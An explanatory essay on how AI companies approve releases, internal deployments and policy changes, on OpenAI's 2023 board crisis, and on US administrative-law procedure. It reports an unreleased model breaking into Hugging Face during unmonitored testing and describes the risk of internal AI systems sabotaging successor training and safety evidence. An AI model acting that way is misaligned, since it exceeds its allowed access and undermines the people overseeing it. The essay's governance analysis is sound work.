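# Procedural safeguards for high-stakes governance decisions inside AI organizations

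## Which decisions are at stake, and who makes them now?

A procedural safeguard is a rule about how an organization makes a decision rather than what it decides. Courts, government agencies and company boards have long followed such rules, which may require them to announce a plan before acting on it, write down their reasons, wait a set number of days, or get more than a bare majority. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have started to write similar rules for themselves. Most of these rules are in frontier safety frameworks, the companies' published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models.

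Procedural safeguards take time, and most business decisions need few of them because a company can try something and change course. The case for safeguards is strongest when a decision is irreversible, meaning that its main effects are impossible or very difficult to undo, because a check afterwards is then of little use.

Such decisions can go wrong in two ways. A false approval lets through an action that the company should have stopped, and a false hold stops an action that should have gone ahead. A false hold can do harm even though the company can release next month what it held back this month. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's frontier safety framework, argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety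 research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. A company with products to sell has an interest in finding this argument persuasive, but it is still right that a hold can do harm.

### Good decisions and accepted decisions

Decision quality means how well a decision uses the evidence available at the time, regardless of how it turns out. During testing in mid-2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. By this standard, the break-in alone does not prove that leaving the model unmonitored was a bad decision. If OpenAI already had test results that pointed to the model's abilities, they would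 be strong evidence that it was.

A decision is legitimate when people, including those who dislike the result, accept it as rightly made. Whether they ought to accept it is a separate question. A decision can easily have either quality or legitimacy without the other. Directors can weigh strong evidence carefully but tell nobody why they acted, and find that staff and investors refuse to go along. A company can also win everyone's goodwill through a long consultation, then release a model based on tests that could never have detected the danger. A safeguard may therefore improve one and not the other. An experiment that asks people whether they felt fairly treated measures acceptance, and a different experiment would be needed to find out whether they also decided better.

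### Five kinds of decision

The most familiar high-stakes decision is whether to release a model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back an exploit that a user has already obtained. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot shut it down.

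A company can also do lasting harm with a model it never releases. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and the victim was an outside company. Anthropic's policy describes a slower danger. AI systems used heavily inside AI companies might get the chance to manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Such sabotage is hard to undo mainly because nobody may notice it until several later models have inherited the problem.

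A company that changes its safety policy can later restore the old text, but it cannot undo what it did under the new one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the RSP, a full rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewrite removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Any model that Anthropic trains or releases under the looser rule will still exist if the stricter rule comes back. Several companies also measure their own risks against what competitors do, so when one of them lowers its standard, it lowers the baseline for the others.

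The removal of a leader can be formally reversed, but trust between the board, executives and staff is much harder to restore. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days.

The last kind of decision is a change in who controls the company. Anthropic, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake, the power to elect most of its directors. Issuing voting shares to new investors is a more ordinary way to shift control. Either way, the people who gain votes usually have a say in any later decision to take those votes away.

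Frontier safety frameworks cover releases, changes to the frameworks themselves and, to some degree, internal use. Corporate charters, shareholder agreements and company law govern dismissals and changes of control, so the approval chains described below do not cover those decisions.

### Anthropic: two people decide, and the board hears afterwards

Anthropic bases these decisions on its Risk Report, which sets out the risks of its models and why the company thinks they are justified. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member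 in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Once they have approved the report, they must "promptly" send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and the LTBT.

Ordinarily, then, the directors learn of the decision but do not make it. The timing also seems to have loosened. According to Stelling and colleagues, under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, the LTBT received deployment decisions before Anthropic went ahead. Notice given "promptly" after approval may still come before a model is released, but it does not have to.

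The one exception involves what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the reasoning that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already impose. If this reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also set out how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

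It makes sense to bring in more people at this point, because every developer can argue that "others are doing it anyway", and the argument gets stronger each time one of them acts on it. The exception's trigger is weak because somebody has to judge whether the comparison with competitors played a major role or only a supporting one. Anthropic leaves judgment calls about interpreting the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose authority the exception limits. Directors or trustees who read the report afterwards could object that the decision should have come to them first, but the company may have acted by then.

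Not every release goes through these steps, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not list a similar sequence of comment, approval and notification for that document. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties do include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions.

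Outside checks exist but are narrow. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the LTBT can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so the review can easily arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review done before the board's, and may require this later.

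The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. The same process applies whether a change corrects a typo or ends a commitment to pause. The policy's changelog lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. Some changes loosened a rule soon after the company had missed it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version extended the interval to six months. The stated reason was that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but an outsider would want someone other than the people who missed the deadline to examine that kind of reason.

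### OpenAI: a committee advises, the chief executive decides, the board may reverse

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. Staff send both to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest further protections or other conditions for release. The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

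The advisory group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI does commit to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

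The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's own power more strongly in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, writing that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. On paper, this is more power than Anthropic's board ordinarily has. But a model can be released without any director voting for it, and if the committee does not intervene, the chief executive's decision stands.

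OpenAI differs from Anthropic in two other ways. Its framework also allows weaker safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer, but board approval is not a condition. Changes to the framework itself follow the same process as a release, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, whereas at Anthropic the board must approve such changes.

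This chain may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as signs of growing risk. The company announced the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Constantin reported, and it had by then paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only once a model seemed to have reached it.

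There is also a dispute over the people whose reports inform these decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute matters more than an ordinary reorganization would, because an advisory committee can only be as good as the reports it receives.

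### Google DeepMind: a chain without names

Outsiders can say much less about Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might review a model: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 replaced all three names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The framework still calls for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework.

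Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company justify a deployment by comparing its risks with those of competitors, which version 2.0 did not. At Anthropic, a decision justified that way goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Outsiders can't tell from Google DeepMind's framework who makes the decision or whether anyone can overturn it, though the company may well have a demanding internal process.

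### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings, including risk governance. A framework scores between 0 percent (no mention) and 100 percent on each criterion, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

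The median overall score was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall. On governance alone, it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that most companies have not adopted good governance rules that already exist.

| | Overall | Risk governance | Board-level risk committee | Executive risk officer | Body that can challenge management |
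|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 20% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less |

Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored well on board oversight, with 90 percent each. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board, the LTBT. Companies did much better at documenting how they reach a go or no-go decision, and most scored at least 50 percent, but the processes they documented mostly leave the decision to executives. Stelling and colleagues conclude that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over these decisions, without enough challenge from the board. They add that wording such as "as appropriate" gives outsiders little basis for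 judging whether a company kept its word.

The scores rate written frameworks, so they can understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. The assessment acknowledges this, and Naver illustrates the problem because it matches OpenAI on board oversight but scores 10 percent overall. The assessment also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 of its policy because version 3 appeared after the assessment had closed. The newer rule that sends some Risk Reports to the board for approval would presumably raise Anthropic's 25 percent score on board oversight. The finding about executive discretion is more reliable than any single score because it rests on the companies' own statements of who decides, and both the current Anthropic text and OpenAI's 2025 text support it.

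### A separate board for internal deployment

Internal use gets the least scrutiny beforehand. If Anthropic deploys a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report reviews how the company made that decision and whether it still seems reasonable. If the company determines that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. In either case, the model may already have been in use for weeks. OpenAI sets some conditions in advance. A model with "High" cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation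 should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company is working on a framework for this.

Documentation can inform a decision, but someone still has to make it. One proposal is to give decisions on internal deployment to a separate board that has no other job. This is appealing because the people most eager to use a new model inside the company are often the researchers whose work it would speed up, and no customers have seen the model yet who might raise an alarm.

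The main objection is that developers produce new internal versions constantly, so a board that had to rule on each one would either delay the work or approve everything without proper review. A threshold would help, and Anthropic's policy already provides one by requiring the company's Risk Reports to cover internal models that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A board that met only for cases like that would have time to read the papers.

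Who appoints the members matters at least as much. The nearest existing model is G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, which consists of four of the company's own managers, including its general counsel. If the chief executive chooses the members of an internal deployment board and can act without them, the board is effectively a second Safety Advisory Group. If the directors appointed the members and only the directors could overturn the members' refusal, the chief executive would no longer control the decision, but that is a much bigger change to ask a company to accept.

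## What went wrong when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors had the legal power to do this, but within five days he was back and most of them were leaving the board. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Most of the people involved testified under oath, in depositions in 2025 and at a trial in spring 2026. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because the trial was not about that question.

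### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Investors had no seats on the nonprofit's board, not even Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

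Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to his sworn October 2025 testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Removal did not seem feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman, but then several directors left. Sutskever took his concerns to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he did not send it to Altman or Brockman.

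After weeks of private discussion, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on November 16 that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman the next day on a video call. MacLellan wrote that week in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (2023) that Brockman was not on the call. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company. In a short public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it did not say what he had been less than candid about.

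Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know about the dismissal beforehand and that a director should have contacted him first, Courthouse News reported. He also testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

The board's position collapsed over the weekend. The directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled the other directors as much more supportive. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him.

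More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to do so, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Field puts the number above 750. By either count, more than nine in ten signed. The signers objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", which they said had undermined OpenAI's mission. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and explained in his deposition that he had come to think OpenAI would be destroyed.

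On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Nadella later acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

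According to the summary, the old board acted within its "broad discretion" but on "an abridged timeframe". It gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no opportunity to address its concerns. The directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can have good grounds for a dismissal it is not required to make, so Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read too much into this finding by concluding that the board should not have fired him.

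The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust but, as Gerut noted, does not explain what caused it. It also says that concerns about "product safety or security" were not the cause. However, McCauley agreed under oath that six incidents had counted against Altman, three of which involved safety reviews, according to deposition extracts published by Heath in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. She said he had wrongly told the board that three enhancements to GPT-4 had all passed review. She also said he had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and had misreported legal advice on whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a review at all.

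Both accounts can be true if the directors were worried about being misled rather than about any particular product. But directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they are told about safety reviews, and someone who read only the summary would not guess that the subject had come up. Altman denies the charge of misleading the board, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the directors (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

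One reason to want the full report is that McCauley testified she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed Taylor as a director. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but was too far removed from the investigation to judge. Along with the summary, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but it did not describe any new procedure for removing a chief executive.

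### Why the directors told nobody

The former directors defend their secrecy by saying that any warning would have let Altman defeat the decision before they could make it. Asked why he had not sent Altman the memo, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". In May 2024, in her first long interview about the dismissal, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024) and gave a similar reason for the secrecy. She said the directors expected him to do everything he could to stop them, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

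This fear was reasonable because only four of the six directors were in favor, so a single defection would have produced a tie. The most likely defector was Sutskever, who worked under Altman, had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, and changed sides within days. The four also could not have given notice to the full board in the ordinary way, because Altman and Brockman were on it.

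They also had grounds to think that Altman would use any delay to change the board's membership. Toner testified that he wrote to the directors in April 2023 that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. The conflict did not exceed the standard the board had recently agreed on. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become more active in overseeing the company. Another of McCauley's six incidents was that Altman had falsely claimed McCauley said Toner should obviously leave the board.

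A hearing would have been of limited use to the directors because they no longer believed Altman. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could rely on what he told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that the decision rested on "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Fortune, 2026). A chief executive can often explain away the incidents in such a pattern one at a time, even if the pattern is real.

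Events after the dismissal strengthen this defence. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reinstate Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. Altman's supporters reversed the decision in five days, so they could probably have prevented it if they had learned of it before the directors signed it.

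But any board could make the same argument about any powerful chief executive. It is a good reason not to warn Altman before the vote, though it is a much weaker reason for failing to check the evidence or prepare an explanation.

### Which missing safeguards would have mattered?

A fuller inquiry could have changed both the decision and its reception. Much of the memo was secondhand, and Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of the people it named because "it didn't occur to me". In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati has since sworn that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had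 cleared a model to skip the review.

The outside directors had talked to Murati themselves, so they were not relying on the memo alone. But if Kwon had confirmed her account in 2023, they would have had a specific falsehood to cite, and if he had contradicted it, they might have lost a vote. Each additional interview would have raised the risk of a leak, but a few conversations through outside lawyers would have been a reasonable risk for a decision this large. Sutskever himself concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

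A hearing for Altman probably would not have changed Toner's or McCauley's mind, but it might have changed Sutskever's, which the directors feared. It would have done more to help people accept the decision, because it would have addressed one of the staff's complaints about the process, though how much hearings help in general would have to be tested by experiment. The board could also have suspended Altman first and heard him before making the dismissal final. This would have addressed the fear that he would prevent the vote, but the staff might have revolted over a suspension too.

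Earlier notice to Microsoft or senior executives would have helped mainly by informing the directors. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and Nadella or almost any senior manager could have told him otherwise. The four directors might then have delayed, or not acted at all. But consulting Microsoft before the vote would have been risky, because it had $13 billion at stake and might have warned Altman. The risk was smaller once the directors had signed on November 16. Calling Nadella that evening would have spared him the surprise, but it would not have won him over without a clearer explanation of the reasons.

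More time would have helped the board win acceptance for its decision more than it would have improved the decision. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and at the trial he also blamed poor legal advice. Nothing in WilmerHale's summary points to an emergency. With an extra week, the directors might have learned that they had misjudged Murati. Toner testified that Murati was willing to serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision, while Toner expected Murati's own support to legitimize it. The directors needed to know this before they named her. But during a long delay, they could have lost a majority that Sutskever had waited at least a year for.

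A higher voting threshold would not have helped. Four of the six directors, already two thirds of the board, voted for the dismissal, and no more votes were available because Altman and Brockman were opposed. Requiring five votes would have made the dismissal impossible, however strong the evidence.

### Secrecy before the vote, silence after it

Once Altman knew that the board had dismissed him, he could no longer prevent the vote, but the directors still gave staff and investors no concrete examples of what had led to their decision. They could have written an explanation among themselves before the vote and released it afterward, while keeping their plan completely secret until then.

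The explanations employees received made things worse. Over the weekend, MacLellan reported, OpenAI told them in a statement that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in its financial, business, safety or security practices, which ruled out most of the reasons they might have accepted. On Sunday the board added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, again without naming an incident. Yet the directors could explain their reasons in private. Murati texted Altman that they had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you".

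The directors may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, and Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team about her own part in the decision. That would justify leaving out names and screenshots, but the directors could still have stated what they knew at first hand. They could have said that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT before its release, or that he had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund while he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director. Giving reasons like these would probably have done more to get the decision accepted than any other missing safeguard, and it would not have put the vote at risk. Even Murati, who shared many of the directors' concerns about Altman, testified that the board had not been transparent and had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

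Even good reasons might not have persuaded employees and executives to accept the dismissal. Employees had a great deal of money tied up in the company, and they could move to Microsoft. When Microsoft was preparing to hire them, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that buying out their equity would cost at least $25 billion. Executives and the board also disagreed about the company's mission in a way that no explanation could have resolved. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

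The board skipped so many steps at once that nobody can tell from this case how much each omission contributed. The case is also famous because the dismissal failed, and boards that remove a chief executive just as abruptly and succeed attract much less attention. The witnesses were recalling events from roughly two or more years earlier, and some had a lot to lose. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. The staff letter is overwhelming evidence that employees did not accept the dismissal, but it is weak evidence about whether the decision was sound, because most of them had never seen the evidence against Altman and could not judge whether the directors had read it correctly.

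## What does the law ask of agencies and company boards before they decide?

Before a US government agency issues a binding regulation, it must announce its plan, take comments and explain its decision. These are most of the steps that OpenAI's directors skipped. A court can cancel the regulation if the explanation is poor. Company directors have much lighter duties, even for decisions worth billions of dollars. The rules for agencies do not bind AI companies, which are private, but they are the most developed example of notice, stated reasons and waiting periods, and judges have tested them for decades.

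### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps for making a federal rule. The agency first publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice cites the agency's legal authority and gives either the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone interested can then submit data or arguments in writing, and the agency must consider those that are relevant. It may also hear people in person. When the agency issues the final rule, it includes "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. It must publish most rules at least 30 days before they take effect.

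People harmed by the rule can then ask a federal court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The court judges the rule on the agency's own record, including the comments and the statement of reasons. The earlier steps constrain agencies largely because a commenter whose serious point is ignored can take it to a judge.

An agency can skip notice and comment for good cause, such as an emergency. It can also skip the 30-day delay, but not the comments, when a rule relieves a restriction. This second exception makes sense if the delay is meant to give regulated businesses time to comply, since they don't need time to comply with a looser rule. It would be wrong for an AI company's safety policy, because loosening a rule puts outsiders at risk, while tightening one mostly inconveniences the company.

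### The evidence and the obvious alternative

The best-known case on what counts as an adequate explanation is about seatbelts. In 1977, US regulators required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. The regulators estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, before the requirement took effect, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withdrew it. The agency had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts in about 99 percent, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and save few lives.

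Insurers sued and won. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had missed an obvious alternative. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still believed were effective, but it did not discuss that option in its statement. Carmakers' lawyers argued against an airbag rule in court, but the justices refused to consider their reasons because the agency had not given those reasons itself.

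The court split five to four over the belts. Surveys had found that people used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones. The agency discounted these surveys because the drivers were unusual and their cars would not start with the belt undone. The majority accepted that criticism but held that the agency could not simply cite "substantial uncertainty" to justify its decision. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so inertia might have raised use among drivers who buckle up only occasionally. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation was good enough.

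The court set out a test for agency rules without deciding whether cars should have airbags. Under the test, a rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be attributed to expert judgment. Agencies do not have to discuss every conceivable option, but this one had to consider airbags because the existing rule already allowed them.

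The agency had to reconsider, and it reached a different decision. According to a later Justice Department court filing, the transportation secretary adopted a new rule requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in from September 1986.

The same test would be useful when an AI company relaxes a safeguard. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after missing a deadline, it said it did so because rushed tests are worse. A reviewer applying *State Farm* could accept that reason and still ask why the company had not chosen a short grace period or a larger testing team. Either might have solved the problem with less loss of safety.

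### Reasons given at the time

In *State Farm*, the court refused to consider the lawyers' reasons because of a rule set forty years earlier in a case about a utility holding company, Federal Water Service Corporation. The company's managers had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while proposing plans to reorganize it. The last plan would have converted those shares into more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found no fraud, but it ordered the managers to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest, because it read earlier court decisions as forbidding such purchases.

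In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the earlier decisions the SEC had relied on did not forbid managers from buying their company's stock during a reorganization. The SEC then offered a better argument, that its long experience of reorganizations showed how much managers can gain by controlling the timing. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been able to base its order on that argument, but it ruled that the agency had not done so and should be judged "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

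Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the court was sending the case back only to make the SEC "use more words". He was partly right, since the SEC rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The duty to give proper reasons changed the decision about passive restraints, but the managers got the same outcome after several more years of litigation.

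OpenAI's old board would have struggled to satisfy the *Chenery* rule. The directors' public statement named no incidents, and McCauley described six only later, under oath. A reviewer following *Chenery* could consider those incidents only if a record from the time showed that the directors had acted because of them. They may well have been the real reasons, but outsiders can't reliably distinguish a real reason recalled years later from one worked out afterward. A short record of the directors' reasons, written before the vote, would have resolved the question.

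### Admitting a change of policy

AI companies revise their safety policies often, so the rule on changes of policy may be the most relevant to them. For decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not treat a single passing swear word on television as indecent. It changed this policy in 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards. It later applied the new policy to two earlier Fox broadcasts, without imposing a penalty. An appeals court threw out the FCC's decision because the agency had not adequately explained why its old reasons no longer held.

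In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court reversed a lower court's ruling by five votes to four and held that an agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

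*Fox* also limits how much evidence a reviewer can demand. The FCC had no study showing that a single swear word harms children, and the majority did not require one, because nobody could run a controlled experiment that exposed some children to indecent broadcasts for years. In *State Farm*, by contrast, the agency could easily have obtained the missing data. Although an AI company likewise cannot produce data on a catastrophe that has never happened, it can produce the results of tests it could have run in a week.

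This standard would stop a company from dropping a commitment without mentioning it. Google DeepMind would have had to acknowledge that it was removing the names of its review councils and explain why. Anthropic would have needed more than an ordinary explanation for ending its commitments to pause, since some employees had relied on those commitments when they joined, and policymakers may have relied on them too. But a company that openly weakens a rule and gives a respectable reason would usually meet the standard. The standard in *State Farm* is more demanding because courts check the reason against the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should keep a strong version of it.

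### Studying the effects before it is too late

Some agency decisions, such as building a dam, are hard to reverse. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025 text), or NEPA, requires a "detailed statement" on any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, including permits for private projects. The statement covers the foreseeable effects, reasonable alternatives, and any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The pre-2023 text, which GovInfo reproduces, referred to commitments of resources in general, without the word "Federal".

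Courts have treated the phrase "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in the National Environmental Policy Act as a deadline, so an agency has to finish its study before it makes such a commitment. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), US fisheries officials had signed an agreement in 1996 to support the Makah Tribe's request to hunt gray whales, then written their environmental assessment the following year. A federal appeals court ordered a new assessment because the officials had already committed themselves before writing the first one. An AI company may make a similar commitment well before a release. Once it has promised a launch date to a large customer, it has in practice already decided to release, and anyone whose safety assessment finds a problem has to get that decision reversed.

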